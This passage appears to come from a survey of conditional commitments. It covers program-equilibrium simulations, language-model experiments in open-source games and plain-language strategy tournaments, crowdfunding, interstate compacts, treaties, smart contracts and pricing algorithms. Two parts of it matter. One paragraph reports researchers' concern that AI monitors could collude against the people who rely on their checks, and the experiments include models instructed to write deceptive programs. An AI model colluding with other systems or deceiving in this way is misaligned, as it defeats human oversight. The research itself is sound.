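*a* and *c* can total at most 8/9 under both conditions, with *a* at 2/3 and *c* at 2/9, so DupocBots must make up at least one ninth of the population. With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, the same calculation gives a minimum of one quarter, because mutual cooperation then has a smaller advantage over mutual defection.

Duclaux and colleagues simulated 1,000 populations that started with random mixtures of the eight programs. A program's share grew whenever it earned more than the population average. Every population reached full cooperation, usually with CooperateBot, TitForTatBot and DupocBot surviving together. DupocBot can establish itself among defectors because it loses nothing by defecting against them and gets 2 whenever it meets a copy of itself. Newcomers with the "secret handshake" spread in the same way in the models of preference adoption.

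### How far the result depends on the programs

Duclaux and colleagues repeated the simulation with seven, ten and twelve programs. Every population reached full cooperation with seven and twelve programs, and 97.5 per cent did with ten. The set of ten includes a program designed to cooperate with everyone except DupocBot. DefectBot gets 3 from it and DupocBot gets 0, which gives defectors an advantage. If the proofs in the two doubtful pairings are short enough for DupocBot to find, 95.9 per cent of populations reach full cooperation with the original eight programs, and the rest are still defecting when the simulation ends.

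All four sets include DupocBot, however, and the payoff table shows that without it, no fully cooperative population of the original bots is in equilibrium. Of the seven that remain, only CooperateBot, TitForTatBot and EBot cooperate with their own copies. EBot defects against CooperateBot, and TitForTatBot defects against EBot, so a fully cooperative population must consist of EBots alone or of CooperateBots and TitForTatBots in any proportion. TitForTatBot can exploit a population of EBots. In the other populations, OBot earns more than 2 if there are any TitForTatBots, and DefectBot earns 3 if there are none.

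The simulations show what selection does once someone has written a program that can cooperate safely with its copies. The 2013 entrants had to invent such a program and get it to work, and their results suggest that writing it was the harder part.

### How much the programs must know

In the simulations above, each program knows exactly which program it faces. Duclaux and colleagues also simulated their partly informed programs. Such a program cooperates if it gives a high enough total probability to opponents with which it would cooperate. Duclaux and colleagues call the required probability the program's caution.

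The researchers varied how much the probabilities reveal about the opponent. At a transparency of 0, all opponents are equally likely, and at 1 the probabilities identify the opponent with certainty. A value of 0.48 means that the information removes 48 per cent of the initial uncertainty on average. Identifying one of eight equally likely programs takes three yes-or-no questions, so a transparency of 0.48 gives about as much information as the answers to one and a half of them. The probabilities favour programs similar to the real opponent, either in how they treat the other programs or in how their code is built.

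| Caution | Transparency needed if similarity is in behaviour | Transparency needed if similarity is in code |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

Cooperation drops sharply when transparency falls below the level in the table. At or above that level, every simulated population ended in full cooperation. Below it, none did, and nearly all ended in mutual defection. In a few narrow ranges of low transparency, populations kept changing and both players cooperated about a fifth of the time. More cautious programs need more information to cooperate, and those that require certainty cooperate only when they have it.

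The exact levels apply only to these eight programs and these two measures of similarity. The single threshold also depends on the assumption about the two doubtful pairings. Under the opposite assumption, high transparency still produces full cooperation, but some ranges of low transparency also permit it with cautious programs.

Duclaux and colleagues think this cooperation would be undesirable between AI systems that are supposed to check each other's work, because the systems would be colluding against the people who rely on the checks. Those people might want to limit what the systems can learn about each other.

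### Language models that read and write strategies

Language models can now do some of the code reading that was too hard for entrants in 2013. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested this with 239 strategies from a public library of programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each model read a strategy's code and predicted whether it would cooperate in all ten rounds against a program that always cooperates. The researchers checked the predictions by running the strategies.

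Because names such as "Tit for Tat" might reveal the answer, the researchers also tested versions of the code without comments or informative class names, and others with every name scrambled.

| Share of correct predictions | Original code | No comments or class names | All names scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 87.6% | 88.0% | 84.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 82.6% | 84.2% | 83.4% |
| GPT-4.1, reasoning step by step | 85.1% | 85.1% | 83.8% |
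| Mistral Small, reasoning step by step | 79.7% | 80.1% | 73.9% |
| Mistral Small, answering at once | 40.2% | 47.3% | 41.5% |

The best models were almost as accurate without the names, so they were not relying on them. Step-by-step reasoning made a large difference to the weaker models. All the models did worse on strategies with random elements, as programs did in 2013.

A model that correctly classified 88 per cent of each type of strategy, cooperative and uncooperative, would classify cooperators as cooperative about seven times as often as it would defectors. Gauthier's argument for constrained maximization requires a ratio of more than two, and the laboratory studies of strangers suggested a ratio of about 1.2.

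The models had an easier task than Gauthier's players, though. They predicted how a strategy treats an unconditional cooperator, which doesn't distinguish CooperateBot from FairBot because both cooperate. A player deciding whether to cooperate needs to know how the other program will respond to the player's own program. The strategies' authors were also not trying to fool a language model.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner therefore had models write programs against each other as well. In each of ten stages, two copies of Kimi K2 each wrote a program, and the two programs played ten rounds of a game. Each program received the other's code when it ran. Before writing the next program, each model could also study its opponent's previous code and the results so far. The researchers told some models to maximize their payoff, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting the opponent, and others to use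 deception where it helped.

The two games were the repeated prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game, in which two players move around a grid collecting red and blue coins. Picking up any coin earns 1 point, but taking one in the opponent's colour makes the opponent lose 2, so a cooperative player collects only its own colour.

All three types generally earned most when they played against the cooperative type. Models told to deceive wrote more programs designed to mislead, but they did not do much better than their opponents. Both the deceptive models and the plain payoff-maximizers exploited the cooperative models, to a degree the researchers describe as moderate.

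The programs examined their opponents' code most in the first stage and much less afterwards. The code still influenced later programs, because the models had begun to read it between stages and to write programs that responded mainly to the opponent's moves. Another language model classified only about 10 per cent of the later programs as showing no reaction to the opponent's previous program. The programs became simpler in the prisoner's dilemma, where many resembled tit for tat, and more complex in the Coin Game, where one looked a move ahead, simulated the opponent's reply and chose the move with the best result.

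This behaviour makes sense in a ten-round game, where a program can respond to defection in the next round. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about a single prisoner's dilemma, where reading the code is the only way to make cooperation conditional.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner used the average payoffs to simulate which type of model would spread. The plain payoff-maximizers took over in the Coin Game. In the prisoner's dilemma, either the cooperative type or the deceptive type could become established, depending on the starting mixture. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner describe the results as approximate program equilibria, but the simulation compares only three sets of instructions, so it does not rule out that someone could write a program that does better against the ones that survived.

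### Strategies in plain language

If a language model has to interpret the other player's code, strategies may not need to be written in code. In Glass's tournament, each strategy is a short document in ordinary English, and a language model decides what the document requires.

In this version of the dictator game, the dictator reads the other player's strategy, then either shares 60 equally or takes it all. Every pair plays twice, so each player is dictator once. To reflect the idea that extra money matters less to someone who already has a lot, Glass values an amount *v* at ln(1 + *v*). A share of 30 is then worth 3.43 and the full 60 is worth 4.11. Adding each player's payoffs from the two roles gives a prisoner's dilemma.

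| Row's total from both roles | The other player shares | The other player takes |
|---|---|---|
| Row shares | 6.87 | 3.43 |
| Row takes | 7.55 | 4.11 |

In Glass's game, a player loses 0.68 by sharing and gains 3.43, about five times as much, when the other player shares. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, a player gains only twice as much from the other's cooperation as they lose by cooperating. Glass's game is therefore more favorable to conditional cooperators, because the gain from getting one more strategy to share makes up for sharing with several that give nothing back.

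Nine strategies took part, and each also played against itself.

| Strategy | Shares with | Total payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Mirror | Strategies that would share with it | 59.06 |
| Cooperation coalition | Cooperative strategies, unless they are too generous to defectors | 59.01 |
| Chivalry | Strategies that would share with an unconditional cooperator | 57.65 |
| Conditional cooperator | Strategies that show a norm of reciprocity | 56.30 |
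| Anti-exploiter | Strategies that seem cooperative or kind | 55.62 |
| Universalizability | Strategies whose copies would cooperate with each other | 55.62 |
| Intelligence | Strategies whose decisions depend on the other player | 52.86 |
| Generous | Everyone | 48.08 |
| Selfish | Nobody | 40.43 |

Selfish came last because only Generous shared with it. If all nine players had been Selfish, none could have gained by switching, so universal selfishness is still an equilibrium. Glass argues that an author who is unsure what others will submit has no reason to choose Selfish. Cooperation coalition never does worse than Selfish against any of the nine players and sometimes does better.

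Mirror's success depends on the judge. Two copies of Mirror face the same regress as two programs that copy each other. They could consistently both share or both take, so the judge had to select the equilibrium. The judge, the language model Claude Opus 4.6, chose sharing, but another judge could reasonably have chosen taking.

Glass had two other models repeat all 81 decisions to test how much the results depended on the choice of model. GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with the original judge on 79 and Claude Fable 5 on 78. The disagreements were over hard cases, such as whether Intelligence follows a norm of reciprocity. A safety filter wrongly flagged Chivalry as a cybersecurity risk and blocked eight of Claude Fable 5's decisions involving it, so an older model made those decisions instead.

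Even rare misreadings can matter, because a player loses 3.43 if its document leads one dictator to misjudge it, but only 0.68 if it wrongly shares with someone. Players therefore have good reason to write clearly, as Schelling's bargainers had reason to make their commitments visible.

Two strategies in the tournament also conflicted in how they treated Generous, an unconditional cooperator. Cooperation coalition takes from Generous because Generous gives to defectors, while Chivalry takes from any strategy that would take from Generous. Glass simulated populations in which strategies with higher payoffs became much more common. About 80 per cent of random starting mixtures led to a population of Mirror, Cooperation coalition and Conditional cooperator, in which Generous died out. In the other 20 per cent, Chivalry survived and protected Generous. PrudentBot's defection against CooperateBot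 raised the same question of whether to exploit unconditional cooperators, and this simulation suggests that either answer can be stable.

### Contracts, mediators and coalitions

In the experiments described so far, a language model could change only its own strategy. Other researchers have tested language models under mechanisms that bind several players at once.

CoopEval, by Tewolde and colleagues, tests six language models in four games, with and without mechanisms such as mediators and contracts. It scores results on a scale from 0 per cent, the payoff if everyone defects, to 100 per cent, the payoff if everyone cooperates. The average score was about 7 per cent with no mechanism, 70 per cent with mediators and 80 per cent with contracts. In a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, these scores would mean average payoffs of 1.07, 1.7 and 1.8.

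The models therefore behaved much as theory predicts for selfish players when they had no binding mechanism, and achieved most of the available gains when they had one. A well-designed mediator in the prisoner's dilemma never leaves a player worse off than defecting would, so the models' shortfall with mediators in that game must have arisen because they failed to adopt a suitable one or because some of them declined to use it.

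People also cooperated far more often when they could promise payments, but they still did not always cooperate. We cannot tell from these figures whether models are better or worse at this than people, because the games and contracts were different.

Fu and colleagues (2026) examine collective failures such as bank runs in FRAIL. A bank run has the structure of a large assurance game. Depositors do best if they all leave their money in the bank, but anyone who expects the others to withdraw should withdraw too. When participants could lead their own coalitions, the share of trials that ended in failure fell from 77 to 26 per cent. This suggests that models can sometimes solve an equilibrium selection problem without an outside authority designing the solution. FRAIL also includes crowdfunding, where contributors must similarly judge whether enough others will give.

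In studies from July and August 2026, agents negotiate contracts in natural language or have the chance to break such contracts. This is closer to how people make agreements, but it requires someone to interpret the contract and someone to make the parties comply, problems that an enforced mechanism removes. Glass's judges disagreed about a few cases even though each strategy was short and the only possible decisions were to share or take. A commercial contract leaves far more room for dispute, and a party that wants to escape it has a reason to look for ambiguities. High cooperation under automatically enforced contracts is therefore an estimate of what agreements can achieve when interpretation and compliance are not problems.

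### Instructions, enforcement and familiar games

Experimenters usually tell language models to maximize their points. This makes the results easier to compare with theory, but it also partly determines how the models behave. When Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner changed only the instructions, the same model wrote mainly defensive programs under one set and tried to exploit its opponent more often under another. A model's behaviour in such an experiment does not show what it would do for a user who gave it a vaguer goal or who also cared about fairness.

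Most of these experiments also have perfect enforcement. In Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's games, the program that a model submits is the one that plays. In Glass's tournament, the judge applies each document as written, so nobody can publish a generous strategy and then take the money. In the tests of contracts and mediators, the environment provides the enforcement. The experiments with people had the same advantage, but it is easier to overlook with software. Publishing a program is a commitment only if the other side can verify that the published program is the one that will run, yet publishing it seems like a commitment in itself.

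Training data are a further problem. The prisoner's dilemma and tit for tat appear in a great many texts, and the strategies that Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner used are public. Scrambling the names removes the most obvious clues, but a model may still recognise the structure of a well-known strategy. The researchers included the Coin Game partly because it has fewer famous solutions, and the plain payoff-maximizers won that game. The cooperative models' success in the prisoner's dilemma may therefore be partly due to their familiarity with it.

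Finally, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner used models available in 2025, and newer ones may read code more accurately. That would not necessarily make them more cooperative, since a model that can find a safe way to cooperate may also be better at finding a loophole. Glass used more recent models as judges, but they only interpreted strategies and had no stake in the outcome.

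## Commitments in use: crowdfunding, compacts, treaties and pricing

Outside the laboratory, someone has to decide whether a commitment's condition has been met, and someone has to enforce the commitment. The arrangements in this section differ most in who enforces them.

| Arrangement | Trigger | What holds people to it afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Kickstarter campaign | Pledges reach a goal by a deadline | The website charges backers' cards |
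| Free State Project | 20,000 signatures | Nothing but the signers' word |
| Wait Until 8th | 10 families in one school grade | Nothing but the parents' word, though they learn who else has signed |
| National Popular Vote Interstate Compact | States with 270 electoral votes | State law and the courts |
| Kyoto Protocol | 55 countries, with a minimum share of emissions | International law, which members can leave |
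| Smart contract | Any condition the code can check | The computers that run the code |

### All-or-nothing crowdfunding

Kickstarter, a crowdfunding website, runs assurance contracts on a large scale. A creator sets a goal and a deadline, and the site collects the pledges only if they reach the goal in time. The site pays no bonus to backers of failed projects, so its record is evidence only about assurance contracts without bonuses.

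In April 2024, Kickstarter's *Stats* listed 624,712 launched projects, of which 257,336 had reached their goals. Of the projects that had ended, 41 per cent had succeeded. The other 59 per cent had attracted 8 per cent of the money, an average of about $1,700, compared with about $28,000 for a funded project. Most of the failed projects probably fell well short of their goals, unless those goals were very small.

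These totals cannot show whether the threshold helped, because every Kickstarter project has one. Indiegogo, a rival site, let creators choose between all-or-nothing funding and keeping whatever they raised. Douglas Cumming, Gaël Leboeuf and Armin Schwienbacher compared the two options in a 2020 article and found that all-or-nothing campaigns set higher goals and were more likely to reach them. But creators who can make use of half the money have good reason to choose to keep whatever they raise, so the two groups had different projects from the start. A site would have to assign the funding rule at random to separate its effect from that of the creators' choice.

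Kickstarter stops enforcing commitments once the creator has the money, so its funding threshold does not protect backers if the creator fails to finish. Ethan Mollick surveyed backers in 2015 and estimated that about 9 per cent of funded projects never delivered the promised rewards.

### The Free State Project

In 2001, Jason Sorens, then a doctoral student at Yale, proposed that 20,000 libertarians move to one small American state and change its politics. The participants later chose New Hampshire. On 3 February 2016, the Free State Project announced its 20,000th signature. Signers then had five years to move, according to Motherboard (2016).

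Most of the signers did not move. In March 2026, five years after the deadline, NHPR's *'The center of NH political thought'* (2026) reported that the project's leaders put the number of movers at around 6,000. The organisation's estimate in the Concord Monitor was 6,000 to 10,000. Even the highest figure is half the number of signatures, and the true compliance rate is probably much lower, because these totals include people who moved before the trigger and perhaps some who never signed. The totals also include people who have since left. The project's director had earlier told InDepthNH that between 3,000 and 7,000 current residents had come through the project, and exact figures are hard to obtain.

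A smaller campaign, the "First 1000" drive in 2008, had a similar result. It gathered 1,000 signers and over 400 movers, according to the project's own history.

The Dartmouth's *Free State Project reaches goal* (2016) reported that close to 2,000 people had already moved by the time of the announcement, although their pledge did not yet require it. Sorens believed that these early movers made the trigger possible. The project had only 8,000 signatures in 2008, and he said that it drew new members because it could advertise what early movers had achieved, such as winning a seat in the state legislature.

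The early movers' success also suggests that 20,000 was not a real threshold. Unlike a footbridge, which is useless until it is finished, the migration could bring benefits early because a few hundred activists can win elections in a small state. By 2026 one of the project's members was majority leader of the state House, and NHPR judged the project a political success despite the shortfall in movers. When benefits grow with each arrival, some people have reason to go first, and the rest can enjoy the results without moving.

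Nobody knows how many libertarians would have moved to New Hampshire anyway. One recent arrival told the Concord Monitor that he expected to save hundreds of dollars a month in taxes, but that his main reasons for moving were social and political.

### Parents' pledges about smartphones

Many parents would rather their child did not have a smartphone, but fear the child will be left out if classmates have them. This is an assurance game, so a parent who is confident that others will wait has no reason to give in. Parents who sign the American pledge Wait Until 8th promise not to give their child a smartphone until at least the end of eighth grade, when children are about 14, provided that ten families in the same grade and school sign. Signers stay anonymous until the tenth family signs, when the organisers send each family a list of the others.

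The trigger produces only the list. Parents face no penalty for buying a phone, but they no longer have to guess whether others are waiting. Wait Until 8th counted more than 145,000 pledges in February 2026. That total does not show how many parents kept their promise, and there is little other evidence. For *Wait Until 8th?*, Stern (2026) interviewed 20 mothers who had first heard of the pledge in 2018, when their children were in third grade. Some waited until eighth grade or longer. Others gave their children phones earlier, usually with few apps and no social media. Stern found that families decided according to their own child's needs, and that the shared timetable was hard to sustain when those needs diverged.

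There is better evidence for a pledge run by Smartphone Free Childhood, a British movement founded in February 2024, because researchers could compare schools. Parents at a school jointly agree not to give their children smartphones until age 14. The organisers say that parents sign less to bind themselves than to show other families in the same school year that they are waiting. *Smartphones and children's mental health* (Veramendi, 2026) compared 329 English primary schools where at least a fifth of families had signed with similar schools where fewer than one in twenty had. After the movement began, the number of pupils recorded as having social, emotional or mental health needs fell by about 8 per cent relative to the comparison schools. Disability claims for children's psychiatric conditions, which a government department decides independently of schools, fell by about 6 per cent in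 the same areas.

The two groups had followed similar trends beforehand, and adult depression, which the pact should not affect, did not change. But the schools were not chosen at random. Veramendi notes that many attempts to start a pact fail, and that success tends to depend on a motivated parent leading it. Such parents might also improve children's lives in other ways, but this would explain the results only if those other improvements began in 2024 and mainly helped the youngest children.

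The study also provides stronger evidence about health than about coordination. It does not measure how many parents delayed buying phones because of the pact, and before the pact existed, some signers had probably already decided to wait. The most direct evidence comes from a single school, where the share of 10- and 11-year-olds with smartphones fell from 75 to 12 per cent within a year, and then to 3 per cent, compared with 73 per cent nationally.

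### The National Popular Vote Interstate Compact

American states choose the president through 538 electors, and nearly every state gives all its electors to the candidate who wins the state. A candidate can therefore win the presidency with fewer votes nationwide than an opponent, as happened in 2000 and 2016. Under the National Popular Vote Interstate Compact, member states would instead give their electors to the winner of the national vote. The compact takes effect only when its members together have at least 270 electors, enough to decide the election.

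A state that joins early gives up nothing until the threshold is met, because it keeps choosing its electors as before. Virginia joined in April 2026 (Lopez, 2026, *Virginia joins a national effort to ensure only popular vote winners become*), bringing membership to 18 states and the District of Columbia, with 222 electors between them (National Popular Vote, *One Plausible Path to Getting the Additional 48 Electoral Votes*).

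The remaining 48 electors could now come from five states where Democrats won full control in the elections of November 2026. At least four of them would have to join, according to NPR's *An effort to circumvent the Electoral College may be within reach* (2026). Pennsylvania has 19 electors, Michigan 15, Arizona 11, Wisconsin 10 and Nevada 6. The other four have 42 without Pennsylvania and 46 without Michigan, so both states must join, along with any two of the other three, unless a state outside the five joins.

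A neighbour whose pledge would decide whether a footbridge gets built has a reason to pledge, because he wants the bridge, but these five states may not want the compact to take effect. All five are closely contested, so presidential candidates court their voters, and that attention would fade if every vote in the country counted equally. The New Republic's *Democrats Win Enough Seats Nationwide to End Electoral College* reports that Nevada's Democratic governor vetoed the compact in 2019 for this reason, and that Michigan's Democrats failed to pass it when they last controlled the state. The governors of Pennsylvania and Nevada have said they are open to signing it. Arizona's governor, who used to support the compact, has not commented recently.

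Lawyers also disagree about whether the compact would bind its members. The Constitution forbids states to make compacts with each other without the consent of Congress, but it also lets each state's legislature decide how to appoint electors. The Congressional Research Service's *The National Popular Vote (NPV) Initiative* sets out both positions. Some observers think Congress must approve the compact because it would affect key parts of the constitutional procedure for electing presidents. The campaign replies that the states alone decide how to appoint electors.

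Members can withdraw from the compact at any time, but a withdrawal in the last six months of a presidential term takes effect only after the next president is elected. The compact governs an election if members have 270 electors on 20 July of that year, exactly six months before the term ends. A legislature could therefore leave in June if the polls looked bad for its party, but not in November after learning the result.

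That rule has never been tested. Freedom Bunker's *The Electoral College May Be The Next Victim Of The 2026 Midterms* (2026) points out that in 2024 Kamala Harris won every current member state while Donald Trump won the national vote, so the compact, had it been in force, would have given him all their electors. Members would have lost little by complying, because he won anyway. They would be far more tempted to break the agreement if a few states could make their own candidate president by doing so. Those states' legislatures could argue that an earlier law cannot take away a power that the Constitution gives them, and courts would have to settle the matter in the weeks before the electors vote.

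### Treaties that wait for enough members

Treaties commonly take effect only after a set number of countries have ratified them. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which limited greenhouse gas emissions from industrialised countries, could not take effect until 55 countries had ratified it, including industrialised countries that together produced at least 55 per cent of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990.

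The United States, with 36 per cent of those emissions, announced in 2001 that it would not ratify. Russia had 17 per cent. The remaining countries together could reach only about 47 per cent, so Russia could decide whether the treaty took effect. It used this position to bargain. In May 2004, on the day the European Union agreed terms for Russia's entry to the World Trade Organization, President Putin said Russia would speed up ratification. It ratified that November, and the treaty entered into force in February 2005.

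This is fairly good evidence that a threshold can change who joins, since Russia would have had much less to bargain with if the treaty had already been in force. But Russia didn't have to cut its emissions to join. Its target was its 1990 level, and its economy had shrunk so much since then that its emissions were already far below that.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, is the usual example of a successful threshold. It required 11 ratifications from countries that together accounted for two thirds of world consumption, and it took effect on schedule in January 1989. Every country eventually joined. The treaty also restricted trade in these chemicals with countries that stayed out. This gave each country a reason to join whatever the others did, so we cannot determine from the treaty's record how much the threshold contributed.

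An agreement that takes effect only if every required member joins gives each of them a veto. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 can enter into force only after 44 named countries ratify it. Several never have, including the United States, China and India, so the treaty is not in force.

A treaty's membership threshold usually applies only once. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty does not end merely because its membership later falls below the number needed for it to take effect. Canada left the Kyoto Protocol after it took effect, and the remaining members were still bound. The popular vote compact's threshold, by contrast, must be met again for each election.

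### Commitments executed by code

A smart contract is a program that runs on a blockchain, a record that many computers keep jointly so that no single party can alter it. Such a program could run the assurance contract for the footbridge, holding the pledges and the organiser's bonus pool in digital currency from the start so that she could not refuse to pay if the fundraising failed. But the program would need an outside report to confirm that she had built the bridge, and whoever supplied the report could lie.

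*Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* (Sun, Stephenson and colleagues, 2023) describes false inputs as one of several weaknesses of such devices. Most of the researchers worked for organisations that build or invest in blockchains, and they argue for more research on the technology, but the problems they report come from systems that handle large sums of money.

Commitments are often visible before they take effect, which can let others exploit them. Suppose a trader submits an order to buy an asset at any price up to 105, when it is selling for 100. The operator who decides the sequence of transactions can see this, buy the asset first at 100, and sell it to the trader for 105. Being seen only costs the trader money, whereas Schelling's house buyer needed the seller to see his commitment so that she would lower her price.

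Operators can also take bribes. Sun and colleagues illustrate this with two drivers at a crossing who follow a randomised traffic signal. A driver who obeys it gets an average payoff of 4.3, but gets 7 when the signal is "go fast" for her and "stop" for the other driver. She would therefore pay up to 2.7 each time for a signal in her favour. The other driver cannot prove bribery from a single unfavourable signal, because an honest operator's signal would sometimes be the same.

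A system can keep its operators honest by penalising cheating after the fact or by requiring a mathematical proof that a program ran as promised. Most working systems use penalties because they are cheaper. But a penalty works only if it is larger than the gain from cheating, and some gains are far larger than anyone planned for. Sun and colleagues cite an incident in April 2023 that caused a loss of $20 million. Mathematical proofs would also meet the main practical need of program games, which is to show that the published program is the one that plays. In 2023 the proof method could handle neural networks the size of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, but it made them 10 to 20 times slower.

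### Price matching

The commitments described so far were meant to benefit the people who made them, and most of them harmed nobody else. When sellers cooperate, though, their customers pay higher prices.

Suppose two shops buy televisions for 300 each and sell them to 100 customers, who divide equally between the shops when prices are the same. If both charge 400, each earns 5,000. A shop that cuts its price to 380 takes all the customers and earns 8,000, so high prices are hard to maintain. Suppose instead that both shops promise to match any lower price. When one cuts its price to 380, the other's customers ask their own shop to match it. The first shop still sells only 50 televisions and now earns 4,000. Neither shop has a reason to cut its price, so both keep charging 400.

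The economist Steven Salop made this argument in 1986. A price-matching promise works like Row's conditional commitment in the prisoner's dilemma, except that keeping the price high takes the place of cooperating, even though the promise looks fiercely competitive. It needs no court or mediator, because customers find the price cuts and report them for free.

However, Morten Hviid and Greg Shaffer showed in 1999 that this argument can fail if claiming the match takes even a little trouble. A customer who would have to find the advertisement and queue at a service desk might as well buy from the cheaper shop, so cutting the price attracts customers again. Low-cost shops may also offer the guarantee to show that their prices are low, since it costs them little. The same guarantee can therefore accompany higher or lower prices, and no one can tell which from its wording.

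### Pricing algorithms

Software makes matching quicker. For a 2023 article, Zach Brown and Alexander MacKay collected prices of allergy medicines from five large online retailers. Some could change their prices every hour, while others changed them once a day or once a week. Brown and MacKay showed that this difference alone can raise prices, even without collusion.

Suppose that two sellers have no costs, and each sells 12 − 2p + r units, where p is its own price and r is its rival's. If they set prices at the same time, both charge 4. Now suppose that one of them, the fast seller, uses software that always sets the most profitable price given the slow seller's price. If the slow seller raises its price by 1, the fast seller raises its own by 0.25. The slow seller therefore loses fewer sales than it would if its rival's price stayed fixed, and it earns more by charging more than 4.

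| | Slow seller's price | Slow seller's profit | Fast seller's price | Fast seller's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both choose at the same time | 4.00 | 32.0 | 4.00 | 32.0 |
| Fast seller's software responds | 4.29 | 32.1 | 4.07 | 33.2 |

Both sellers gain and their customers pay more. The fast seller still charges less than the other, which matches what Brown and MacKay observed. A shopper who saw only that retailers with better software charged less might wrongly conclude that the software had lowered prices.

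Stephanie Assad and three co-authors studied German petrol stations after pricing software became widely available in 2017. They had to infer which stations had adopted it from pricing patterns. Where two stations competed, profit margins rose only if both had adopted the software. Margins did not rise at stations with no local competitor, which suggests that the software weakened competition and did not merely help each station judge demand.

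Sophie Calder-Wang and Gi Heung Kim found that American landlords who used pricing software raised apartment rents more than other landlords in good times but cut them more in bad times, which kept apartments from standing empty. They also found that rents were higher overall where more landlords used the software, including in buildings that did not use it.

Courts have mostly asked whether sellers agreed on anything or shared private information. In 2015, an online poster seller pleaded guilty to price fixing after he and his competitors agreed to coordinate prices and used software to do it. In August 2025, a federal appeals court rejected a claim against Las Vegas hotels that had licensed the same pricing software, because using it did not by itself restrain competition between them. That November, the rental software company RealPage agreed to a proposed settlement with the Department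 of Justice that would stop it from using competitors' current private data to recommend rents. None of this would affect Brown and MacKay's two sellers, who have no agreement and respond only to public prices.
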